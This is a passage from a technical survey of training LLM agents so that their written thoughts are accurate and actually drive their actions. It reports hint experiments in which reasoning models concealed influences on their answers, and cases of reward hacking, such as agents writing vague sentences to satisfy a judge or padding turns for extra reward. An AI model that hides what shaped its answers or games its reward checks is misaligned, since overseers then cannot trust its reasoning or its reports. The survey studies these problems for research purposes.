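All of these puzzles take a single turn. The same measures can easily be applied to agents by using the next action in place of the answer, but the proportions do not carry over because the benefit of reasoning depends so much on the task.

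Training agents without thoughts has also had mixed results. In RAGEN, agents trained this way did worse on Bandit and about as well on Sokoban. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a web agent that learned by imitating a stronger model, not by reinforcement. It succeeded at 41.5% of tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but only 33.6% when trained on examples with the reasoning deleted.

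Unlike the other tests, removing thoughts during training shows whether an agent needs to write thoughts to learn the task, not whether any particular thought determined an action. An agent trained without thoughts may learn a way of acting that an agent trained with thoughts never uses.

Truncation is also more complicated in agents, because an earlier thought can influence a later action. Mouseli and Moayedi separated the effects of earlier and fresh reasoning by varying which earlier text stayed in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, keeping its earlier reasoning and replies reduced violations from about 5 to just over 1 per 100 decisions. When it reasoned afresh at each turn, keeping the old reasoning made almost no difference in eight-turn episodes but reduced the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7% in 16-turn episodes.

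An agent's earlier thoughts can also cause mistakes. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With both fresh reasoning and the old notes, it moved the file in 21. Because a thought that has no effect on its own turn may still cause a mistake in a later one, an auditor should run one test that removes only the current thought and another that also removes the earlier ones.

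Another difficulty is that a model can favor the right action before reasoning when it has few to choose from. It is unlikely to guess the answer to a sudoku, but the grid-world agent gave Right a high probability before it had reasoned. A thought that raises the probability of Right from 0.66 to 0.95 produces a divergence of 0.07, while one that raises the probability of Down from 0.14 to 0.95 produces a divergence of 0.39. The second score is five times as high although both thoughts lead to the same final probability, so scores should be compared separately for each action.

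None of these studies tracked causal importance while training an agent on multi-turn tasks with an outcome reward. Yu and colleagues' result is a good reason to measure causal importance in such agents, but we can't use it to predict what we would find.

### Planted hints

An older kind of test changes the question rather than the reasoning. The researcher asks the model a question once normally and once with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

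In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count explained very little of the difference between models. The rate was lowest for hints that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given before (35.5%) and highest for answers from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%).

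Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. For the same Qwen3.5-27B responses, the rate was 68.3% with one judge and 98.9% with another procedure, so a ranking of models by a single judge is not very reliable.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that a thought can be incomplete, because it omits the hint, and still carry the hint's effect to the answer. If the hint is a professor's opinion, for instance, it might lead the model to list only the arguments for one option, and those arguments might then determine the answer.

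They separate the two routes by mixing inputs and thoughts. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the reasoning it produces, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same with the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h,c) - p_h(x,c)], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x,c_h) - p_h(x,c)]$$

The direct effect (NDE) measures how much adding the hint changes the probability of the hinted answer when the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect (NIE) measures the change when the hint is left out but the old reasoning is replaced with the reasoning produced with the hint. Suppose the probability is 0.10 at first, 0.40 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so a good part of the hint's influence comes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions a professor.

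Zaman and Srivastava tested reasoning that their judge had marked as not mentioning the hint. With the professor hint, they found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The judge caught only 31% of the real mentions, but when they repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, the conclusions held. Among larger models, Qwen3-32B showed the effect on one of two sets of questions. With a hint hidden in metadata, its reasoning made the hinted answer *less* likely.

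The hint test therefore measures whether a model discloses an influence, which is useful to know about an agent that may have learned a shortcut. For example, an auditor could add a label such as "most popular" to a wrong product in WebShop and see whether the agent buys it and whether its thoughts mention the label. But whether the thoughts mention the label would not show whether they determined the purchase.

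### Unfamiliar text and easy tasks

Cutting or editing a thought produces text that the model would rarely have written itself. The model may then act differently because the input is strange, which would make the thought look more important than it is. Lanham and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced reasoning with dots, because on some questions long rows of dots made the answers slightly worse than no reasoning. In the web-agent experiment, training on thoughts cut to 500 characters gave a success rate of 31.0%, lower than training on no thoughts.

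Controls can show how large this problem is. For example, the neutral sentence in the grid world disturbed the text without recommending a move. Cutting the thoughts off at the end of a sentence is also safer than cutting them off mid-sentence.

An auditor can avoid unnatural text by having the agent write ten thoughts about the same observation and sampling ten actions after each. If the agent always moves left after some thoughts and always moves right after others, the thoughts determine the action, because nothing else in the input has changed. If it moves left about eight times out of ten after every thought, they probably don't. This test takes more computation and reveals little when the ten thoughts are nearly the same.

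The other common objection is that easy tasks need no reasoning, so a low score is not a fault. This is right as far as performance goes. The model in Lanham and colleagues' experiments answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without reasoning, so there was no reason to want its answers to depend on the reasoning. But a low score matters to anyone who reads the thoughts to find out why the agent acted, because thoughts that don't affect the action can't explain it.

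How easy a task is also depends on the model. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on sums, reasoning mattered less as the models grew and more as the sums got longer. An auditor who keeps the same test tasks while the agents improve should therefore expect the thoughts' causal importance to fall, and will need harder tasks to test whether the thoughts matter when the agent needs them.

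## Rewarding thoughts that describe the environment correctly

If rewarding success alone doesn't keep an agent's thoughts accurate, the obvious remedy is to reward the thoughts too. Developers can do this by checking for tags, which takes little compute, or by having a second model rewrite every thought, which takes much more.

### Penalties for missing tags

In RAGEN, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward when an output lacked the think or answer tags. Under GRPO, even this small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose 16 attempts at a puzzle all fail and get the same score, except for one that loses 0.1 for a missing tag. That attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, and each of the others gets about +0.26.

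An agent should therefore quickly learn to write the tags. But once every attempt has them, the penalty no longer distinguishes between attempts and has no further effect. In the example, an attempt with nothing between its think tags gets the same +0.26 as one with a careful description of the grid. Because the penalty depends only on the tags, the thoughts in RAGEN could shrink even while it was in force.

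A stricter format can require particular content. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project by many of the RAGEN researchers, compared five formats. It used PPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. The model had to play Sokoban and FrozenLake (without slippery ice), find objects in a simulated home, move things with a robot arm and write code that reproduces a picture. It saw the Sokoban and FrozenLake grids as images, which it could easily misread.

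The agent earned 0.5 per turn for following its format. The scores below are success rates, except for the picture task, which has a similarity score:

| What the agent had to write | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Home | Robot arm | Picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Any thought | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Present state and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
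| Reasoning and next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Present state, reasoning and next state | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The full format has the best average, but more than half of its lead over free thoughts comes from the robot arm. Those results probably come from very few tests, because the score for each of the four robot skills is always a multiple of one eighth, which suggests eight tests per skill, or 32 in total. If so, agents using the full format succeeded 29 times and agents using free thoughts succeeded 21 times. The zero for agents that described only the present state looks more like a failed training run than evidence against descriptions.

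### Comparing the statements with the true state

None of these five agents had to write anything true. In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues also rewarded accuracy:

1. The agent describes the present state, explains its choice, predicts the next state and gives a command.
2. The environment carries out the command and supplies the true positions before and after it. In Sokoban, these are sentences such as "target0 is above and on the left side of box0".
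3. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares the description with the positions before the command and the prediction with the positions after it.
4. The agent earns 0.5 for each statement that the judge marks as correct.

As a formula, the state reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t^{\mathrm{reason}} = \beta_s\, \mathbb{I}(\hat{s}_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, \mathbb{I}(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the true states, $\hat{s}_t$ and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ are the agent's statements about them, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Both weights, $\beta_s$ and $\beta_w$, are 0.5. Wang and colleagues first tried to measure the match with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, but it was not sensitive enough to details of position.

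The judge's instructions are lenient. In one example, the box is above and to the right of the player, and the target is above and to the left of the box. A description counts as correct if it gives only "above" for the box and only "left" for the target, even though this leaves out half of each relationship. A prediction also counts as correct if the box ends up on the target, whatever the agent wrote.

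The total reward for a turn also includes the 0.5 for format and the reward from the game. In Sokoban, the agent gets 10 for solving the puzzle and 1 for a box on its target, and loses 0.1 for each step before it finishes. It has at most three turns, so it can earn at most 3 points for true statements, which is small enough to keep solving the puzzle worthwhile.

But the agent can get more reward by taking more turns. If it could finish in two turns but uses all three, it can gain up to 1.5 more for format and true statements and lose only a few tenths in step penalties. A strong discount on later turns would remove this incentive. So would averaging the format and truth rewards over turns instead of summing them.

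### Credit for turns and tokens

In the basic version of VAGEN, the whole task reward arrives at the last token of the trajectory. If the state reward arrived there too, a true description in turn one and a false one in turn three would be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate advantages in two stages, a method they call Bi-Level GAE (for generalized advantage estimation, the usual way to calculate advantages in PPO). The first stage gives each turn an advantage:

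$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

Here $V_t$ is the critic's prediction after the agent has written its output for turn $t$ but before the reward arrives, and $\gamma$ is the discount between turns. $\delta_t$ measures how much better the turn went than the critic predicted, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the later turns' differences is credited to turn $t$.

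The second stage adds each turn's advantage at the turn's last token and works backwards, adding any change in the critic's prediction at each token. If a false description lowers the critic's prediction, the advantage falls for that sentence and the text before it. If the prediction doesn't drop there, the lower-than-predicted reward reduces the advantage of the whole turn, including the command.

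### One Sokoban turn

This invented example takes its reward values from VAGEN and its starting position from the RAGEN attempt with two false thoughts. The box is directly above the player, the target is one row above the box and one column to the right, and there is a wall to the player's right. The correct move is Up.

| Attempt | Description | Prediction | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
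| A | "The box is above me" (true) | "The box will be left of the target" (true) | Up | 1.4 |
| B | "The box is on my left" (false) | "The box will be below the target" (false) | Up | 0.4 |
| C | "The box is above me" (true) | "The box will still be above me" (true) | Right | 1.4 |

Each attempt gets 0.5 for its format and loses 0.1 for the step. A and C also get 0.5 for each true statement. Without the state reward, all three would have scored 0.4.

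Suppose the critic doesn't distinguish between the descriptions and predicts a reward of 0.9 for the turn in both cases. If later turns go as predicted, A has an advantage of +0.5 and B has −0.5. Training now discourages the false description, but it also discourages B's correct move. This side effect should average out if false descriptions accompany good and bad moves equally often.

Attempt C is more worrying because the agent walks into a wall, correctly predicts that nothing will change, and earns as much for the turn as A. Its prediction would also have been true after Up, because the player follows the box. A can earn more than C only through the later reward for solving the puzzle. The dark-room agents, which were also rewarded for prediction, ended up completing no tasks.

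### Results with and without the state reward

With the state reward and the two-stage advantages, the 3B agent's average score rose from 0.76 to 0.82. With the same thought format, GRPO reached 0.54 and PPO with one advantage per turn reached 0.55. Ordinary PPO reached 0.26, because it also trained the model to produce the observations, which the agent had not written. GPT-5 scored 0.75 without training on the tasks.

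Sokoban, which rose from 0.61 to 0.79, accounts for about 60% of the overall improvement from 0.76 to 0.82. Wang and colleagues call the gap on the robot arm especially prominent, but a rise from 0.91 to 0.97 would be only two more successes in 32 tests. The picture task had no state reward because it has no changing world to describe.

On Sokoban, a 7B version of the same model improved from 0.63 to 0.92, while InternVL3-2B, from a different family, improved only from 0.36 to 0.39.

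These comparisons change the reward and the credit calculation together. The training curves for each change alone suggest that the state reward helped consistently and the two-stage advantages less reliably. In a separate Sokoban test with free thoughts, the agent scored 0.43 both with and without two-stage advantages, so the state reward probably contributed most of the gain in Sokoban. However, an agent with free thoughts scored 0.57 in the main comparison. If the two runs used the same settings, chance alone can produce a difference of 0.14, which is not much less than the 3B agent's gain of 0.18. The 7B agent's gain of 0.29 is harder to explain by chance.

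### Sentences that satisfy the judge

Some agents learned to write sentences that suited many positions. Late in FrozenLake training, one wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" (the gift marks the goal) both when the player reached the goal and when the goal was above and to the right. The sentence is true whenever the agent's plan works, so a skilled agent could write it before every final move and usually be right without describing the route or the holes. Wang and colleagues found this habit more pronounced with the two-stage advantages, which make training better at exploiting whatever the judge accepts.

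Their remedy has two parts. First, a language model only converts the thought into a list of facts, and a program compares this list with the list of true facts. The program calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of stated facts that are true with the share of true facts that the agent stated. If there are three true facts and the agent states only one of them, these shares are 1 and 1/3, and F1 is 0.5. Vague statements therefore no longer get full marks.

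Second, the agent loses 0.1 if it writes one of its most frequent sentences and the F1 score is below a threshold (0.7 in Sokoban). The F1 condition matters because an agent that often sees the same situation should be free to describe it in the same words.

Even so, phrasing became more uniform during training both with and without the state reward. An agent can earn a reward for accuracy without varying its phrasing, so developers still need to measure how much its thoughts depend on the input.

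### Correcting thoughts instead of scoring them

A reward can only reinforce thoughts that the agent already writes. If the agent almost never reads its cards correctly, rewarding correct readings has little effect. In GTR (Guided Thought Reinforcement), Wei and colleagues had a second model supply better thoughts for the agent to imitate.

Their main task was the card game in which they had observed thought collapse. The agent must build a formula that equals 24, adding one number or symbol at a time. One hand printed in the paper shows how badly an agent trained with a reward for actions alone misread the image. Over ten turns with the same four cards, the agent listed seven different sets of cards in its thoughts. Its last seven commands were all illegal, so the formula stayed at "(10-" while the agent kept trying to add a 7, an 8 or a 2.

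GTR adds a correction to every turn:

1. The agent writes a thought and an action.
2. GPT-4o, the corrector, receives the image, the current formula and the thought. It checks the cards, the proposed formula and the chosen action.
3. The corrector can call a program that finds every formula worth 24 for the cards it has recognised.
4. If the thought is wrong, the corrector rewrites it.
5. The training algorithm stores the correction and updates the agent on both the game's rewards and the stored thoughts.

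The update minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(s,a) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(s,c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(s,c) = -\sum_{l} \log \pi_\theta(c_l \mid s, c_{<l})$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $c$ the corrected thought, with tokens $c_l$. The first loss is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed. The second is small when the agent would probably have written the corrected thought itself. A token the agent gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training can therefore reduce the loss most by raising the probability of tokens the agent was unlikely to write.

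The 7B agent solved 17.5% of hands with GTR, compared with 2.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 11.0% after imitating the corrections alone. Some hands have no solution. GPT-4o solved 13.5% with the formula program and 2.5% without it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent surpassed its corrector. But all their own scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they tested 200 hands. The 95% interval for the agent's four-point lead over GPT-4o with the program would then run from about −3 to +11 points, so that lead is uncertain, while the advantage over reinforcement learning alone is clear.

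In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, GTR reached 17% from images alone, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 4%.

The ablations show which parts of the method mattered in the card game:

- When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on imitation, the agent did not reach the same success rate, and its thoughts showed signs of collapsing again.
- Without the formula program, the corrector's thoughts made little sense, and the agent's performance did not improve.
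- Using only recent corrections, instead of sampling from all of them, gave early gains that soon stalled.
- Imitating the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts worked worse, because the corrector sometimes approved actions that did not match the thoughts.

They also tried having a vision-language model score the thoughts, which is closer to VAGEN's approach. The agent earned somewhat more total reward but did not solve more hands. Two differences from VAGEN may explain why. VAGEN's judge received the true state from the environment, so it did not have to read the image itself. The card-playing agent also started with a success rate of only 3%, so it probably wrote few good thoughts for a score to reinforce.

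### A teacher made from the agent itself

The corrector is expensive, and a cheaper one may not work. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR-Turbo*, trained the same 7B agent for 15,000 steps with three different correctors:

| Corrector | Agent's success | Cost of the corrector | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | $147 | 86 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.5% | $19 | 110 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | $4 | 56 hours |

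GTR-Turbo replaces the corrector with a single model made by combining the parameters of the agent's earlier checkpoints, the copies saved during training. In one training run, this merged model was steadier and more successful than the current agent, so it could serve as the agent's teacher. Training either has the agent imitate the teacher's thoughts or reduces its reward as its token probabilities move away from the teacher's.

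Wei and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which solved 22.0% of hands after supervised training. Reinforcement learning alone reduced that to 3.5%. With GTR, the model solved 44.5%. The two versions of GTR-Turbo reached 48.0% and 53.5%, in about half of GTR's training time and at 40% of its computing cost.

The merged teacher has no information about the cards beyond what earlier versions of the agent had learned. Its success suggests that much of GTR's benefit for a competent agent comes from keeping its thoughts from degenerating, rather than from new information. The weaker agent in the original experiments evidently did need new information, since it failed to improve when the corrector ran without its formula program.

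A merged teacher can also preserve mistakes. If all the checkpoints confuse two cards, the agent matches the teacher better by confusing them too. Wei and colleagues call the version based on token probabilities "almost unhackable", but that applies only to agreement with the teacher, not to whether the thoughts are true.

### Which method suits which task

| | VAGEN | GTR | GTR-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
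| Needs | The true state before and after each action | A corrector that can solve the task, perhaps with a tool | An agent that is already fairly competent |
| Reported cost | Sokoban: 40 GPU hours and 23 million judge tokens | Card game: 86 hours and 33.5 million corrector tokens | No outside model and about half of GTR's time |
| Main weakness | Vague or generic statements can satisfy the judge | The agent may copy the corrector's errors | The agent may copy its own earlier errors |

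The overheads come from different tasks and hardware, so they are only a rough guide. For a game or simulator, the true state is usually already available, and comparing thoughts with it is the natural choice. On a real website, the page's code may supply part of the state, but nobody has a complete record of it. A corrector may be the only option there, and developers should first check how often its corrections are right.

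### The case against fixed formats

Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking by Doing*, argue that prescribed steps such as VAGEN's may help at first but eventually stop a model from finding better ways to think. Their method, WMAct, changes how the agent interacts with the environment instead of rewarding the content of its thoughts.

It has two parts. The first multiplies the outcome reward by the share of actions that changed the state. In the RAGEN attempt with two false thoughts, six of the nine commands changed the grid, so the agent would keep two thirds of the reward for success, with no deduction for the false thoughts.

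Harmless extra moves can raise this factor, although Shu and colleagues consider it hard to game. An agent with four effective actions out of five keeps 80% of the reward. If it adds five steps back and forth, nine of its ten actions are effective and it keeps 90%.

The second part gradually lowers the limit on the number of turns. Every 100 training iterations, it sets the limit halfway between the average and the highest number of turns in recent attempts. If the average is 6 and the highest is 20, the new limit is 13. The agent can explore freely at first but must later plan more of its moves in advance.

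They trained an 8B model on text versions of three games and tested whether it could solve each one in a single turn. These are the success rates in percent:

| Training | Sokoban | Maze | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in one turn | 49.1 | 75.0 | 38.9 |
| Several turns | 64.2 | 83.7 | 39.2 |
| WMAct | 78.6 | 88.1 | 62.2 |

On Sokoban puzzles with a larger grid or an extra box, WMAct solved about half, while the agent trained on whole plans solved fewer than 3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, practice over several turns did not improve single-turn performance in the same way. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker ability to reflect and correct itself, so the method may suit only models that already reason well.

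These results show that an agent can learn a great deal without a reward for its descriptions. They don't show that fixed formats are harmful, because none of the agents in the comparison used one. WMAct's prompt also requires the model to use think tags, analyse the current state, reflect on its previous actions and plan the next step. This is a looser version of the structure Shu and colleagues criticise.

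VAGEN's experiments contain better evidence for their objection. The agent's success in Sokoban fell from 0.61 to 0.28 when it had to give positions as coordinates instead of ordinary sentences, and to 0.49 when it had to draw the grid in symbols. Predicting the next state without describing the present one was also worse in Sokoban than thinking freely. On the robot arm, where the prompt already gave the objects' coordinates, coordinates did slightly better than sentences. A fixed format can therefore hurt performance when it requires information the model can't reliably extract from the image. Developers should compare any format with free thoughts on their own task before adding a reward for accuracy.

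### Does the agent use the correct description?

The state reward in VAGEN improved performance in Sokoban, but that doesn't prove that the agent used its descriptions to choose its moves. Practice at describing images may have improved how the model processes them, and it could then choose better moves directly from the image. Behavior like Attempt C in the worked example could also persist for a while during training, since an agent can earn the state reward without using what it has written.

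In Sokoban, agents without thoughts did as well as agents with free thoughts, so the image alone was enough for the moves they had learned. In FrozenLake, agents without thoughts solved 9% of the puzzles, while agents with free thoughts solved 68%, which makes it more plausible that the written thoughts contributed there. But this evidence is limited because it compares separately trained agents, none of which had a state reward.

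A more direct test is to hide the image after the agent has written its description, then make it choose a command from the text alone. If it still chooses well, the description contains enough information to act on. The auditor can then keep the image hidden, substitute a description of the mirrored position, and check whether the agent's left and right moves switch. If the image is restored, the swap becomes an ordinary test with a corrupted thought, and a good agent may rightly reject the false description.

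## Rewarding reasoning that is checkable and used

Training can reward an agent for more than success without requiring it to describe its environment. A program can check each move or intermediate result, or measure how much the reasoning contributes to the answer. These rewards still need another source of information, such as a solver for the game or a second model that reads the reasoning.

### A step reward from a solver

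Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained agents on three games that ordinary programs can already play well. At every turn, such a program (the solver) works out the best moves from the agent's current position. The agent's move $a_t$ then earns

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is one of the solver's best moves} \\ 0 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is any other legal move} \\ -1 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is illegal or unreadable} \end{cases}$$

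In Sokoban, the best moves are the first moves of the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, they are correct entries in cells with only one possible number or, if there are none, in the cells with the fewest possibilities. A legal but incorrect Sudoku entry also scores −1. In Minesweeper, the solver isn't given the mines' locations, so it lists every layout that fits the numbers on the board. If a cell has a mine in 3 of 12 possible layouts, its risk is 25%. The agent earns +1 for opening a certainly safe cell or flagging a certain mine or, if it has to guess, for opening the least risky cell.

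The agent writes four responses at each position, each with its own move, and the game continues with one of the highest-scoring moves. Each response's advantage starts from its reward minus the average reward of the four, and training ignores the group if all four scored the same. A success at the end of the game therefore can't reinforce a false thought from the first turn.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each game separately, with these success rates in percent:

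| | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Solver's step reward | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Solver playing by itself | 100 | 100 | 78.6 |

VinePPO also gives each step its own credit, but estimates it by letting the agent play on from that step several times. An agent that almost never wins learns little from such estimates, which may explain why VinePPO did no better than GRPO.

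The solver's reward probably explains only part of the improvement. The agents trained with it used 64 starting positions per update, compared with 32 for GRPO, and using more positions also helped in RAGEN-2. Total computation also differed. But the gaps in Sudoku and Minesweeper are large enough that the step reward very likely accounts for much of them.

In another Sokoban test, the researchers randomly swapped the scores of best moves and other legal moves. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with 20% of the scores swapped and to 16.8% with 40%. With a share $p$ swapped, the average advantage of a best move over another legal move shrinks from 1 to $1-2p$, which is 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. We would expect the agent trained with 40% swapped to do worse, so its slightly higher success rate is probably due to chance. Both results show that the method depends heavily on an accurate solver.

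### What the solver leaves unchecked

The solver evaluates only the move. This is clear from the three attempts used earlier to illustrate VAGEN, the method that rewards true descriptions. The box was directly above the player, Up was correct, and there was a wall on the right:

| Attempt | Description and prediction | Move | VAGEN's reward for true statements | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
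| A | True | Up | 1 | +1 |
| B | False | Up | 0 | +1 |
| C | True | Right, into the wall | 1 | −1 |

VAGEN's reward gives A and C the same score, and the solver's reward gives A and B the same score. Adding the two rewards would rank A first, so developers who have both a solver and the true state could try combining them. The −1 assumes the game treats walking into a wall as illegal.

The step reward can still improve thoughts indirectly. If thoughts that get the box's position wrong usually lead to bad moves, responses containing them will score below the others from the same position. Yuan and colleagues give one Minesweeper example in which the agent trained with the step reward combined neighbouring clues to find a safe cell, while the agent trained on outcomes proposed a random cell. They did not measure how often the agents' thoughts were true or whether those thoughts determined the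 moves.

They also tested transfer to other tasks. A model trained on mathematics and the three games with step rewards succeeded at 16.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 11.0% when the games used outcome rewards. Its WebShop score rose from 32.8 to 42.0 points, but it fully satisfied only 1.3% of the instructions. WebShop's fixed rule of buying the first result averaged 45.6 points, so the higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

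Most practical tasks have no solver, so for airline and retail customer service, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to supply reference actions. On held-out retail tasks, Qwen3-8B trained with these references succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% when trained with GRPO. On airline tasks the figures were 46.4% and 34.8%, a difference of only eight attempts out of 69. The agent may also lose reward for a good action that is missing from the stronger model's references.

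### Checking intermediate results

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, check particular things the agent produces along the way, which doesn't require a solver. The reward for turn $t$ of an attempt with $T$ turns is

$$r_t = w\,\mathbf{1}\{t=T\}\,E + (1-w)\,p_t$$

where $E$ is the score for the final answer and $p_t$ is the weighted score of the checks at that turn. The check scores for a whole attempt add up to at most 1. For the first 50 updates, $w$ is 1, so only the answer counts. After that, training draws a random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

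The checks are fixed rules. For questions that require research, they include checking that quoted evidence appears in its source. For code, they rerun the agent's own tests and trace the versions of the program. For images, they repeat the crops the agent made and compare its claims with its answer. For mathematics, they test whether equations between numbers hold, so an agent that writes "12 × 4 = 48" passes even if it should have added the numbers.

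Xu and colleagues compared several rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source, using Qwen3.5-4B:

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.8% |
| Annotated evidence only | 47.3% |
| Final answer only | 57.7% |
| Final answer and a model judge | 58.3% |
| Final answer and fixed checks | 60.2% |
| Final answer and annotated evidence | 61.4% |

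Rewarding evidence alone hardly improved the answers, so the checks can support an outcome reward but not replace it. The fixed checks added 2.5 points without any annotations, about two thirds of the gain from annotated evidence. They also added 2.5 points with PPO instead of GRPO. Across five sets of tasks, the fixed checks raised the average from 45.0% to 48.0%, while a model judge raised it to 46.4%. The judge did slightly better than the fixed checks on visual mathematics, where the checks could confirm that a crop was real but not that the agent had understood it.

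The checks also provide a signal when all attempts get the same outcome, but GRPO can exaggerate it. Suppose four attempts all answer correctly, but one has a check score of 0.9 while the other three pass every check. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so that attempt gets about the same negative advantage as a single wrong answer among three correct ones. The weight $w$ has almost no effect, because it scales the difference and the spread equally. A minor or faulty check can therefore have a large influence once the agent has mastered a task.

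Other methods use annotations that specify what the model should find. *LongRLVR* (2026) adds a reward for selecting the relevant evidence from a long text. This outperformed both supervised training and training that rewarded only answers. *Metacognition as Reward* (2026) compares the model's statement of what it needs to know with a list of required knowledge for each problem. Both methods need a person or another model to prepare the annotations.

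### Rewards for tagged reasoning

A developer can also reward particular kinds of reasoning, such as planning and reflection. In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had agents tag their steps by kind of reasoning. Fixed rules rewarded tagged steps that contributed to solving the task, and training combined this reward with one for the outcome. Their 7B agent succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest unseen tasks. They also report fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors.

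Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, tested a simplified version. The agent tags each action as exploration, planning or formatting, and a program gives the step a score by matching the text of the action against its tag. The simplest way to combine the scores is an average:

$$R = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4}{4}$$

Here $g_1$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the other three terms are the average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. Cheng and colleagues also trained a small model to write better formulas from the same four terms. One of its formulas was $g_1 + g_2 g_3/2 - g_4/3$. A successful six-step attempt with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has $g_2 = 0.5$, $g_3 = 1$ and $g_4 = 0$, so the formula gives 1.25.

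These are the ALFWorld success rates, in percent, for a 1.5B model:

| Reward | Familiar objects | New objects | New types of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 71.1 | 29.7 |
| Average of outcome and tag scores | 88.1 | 85.4 | 30.5 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 56.3 |
| Learned formula | 91.0 | 89.1 | 65.0 |

With the simple average, the tags improved success on familiar types of task by 11 to 14 points but made almost no difference on new ones. An agent could produce this pattern by learning which tag goes with which familiar action. RLVMR's own rules transferred much better, but Cheng and colleagues took those results from the RLVMR paper, so the training conditions were not identical.

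None of these scores shows that the agent used its tagged thoughts. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* makes the same objection to rewards for steps that look like reflection or verification. Successful attempts may contain more reflection even if the reflection didn't cause the success. The paper proposes deleting or replacing a step to estimate how much it contributed to the result. This is closer to the tests of whether thoughts determine actions, but takes more computation than matching a tag.

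### Bonuses for sufficiency and causal importance

Yu and colleagues turned their two measures into rewards: sufficiency (SR), or whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone, and causal importance (CIR), or how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They added one at a time to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{out}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\mathrm{out}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

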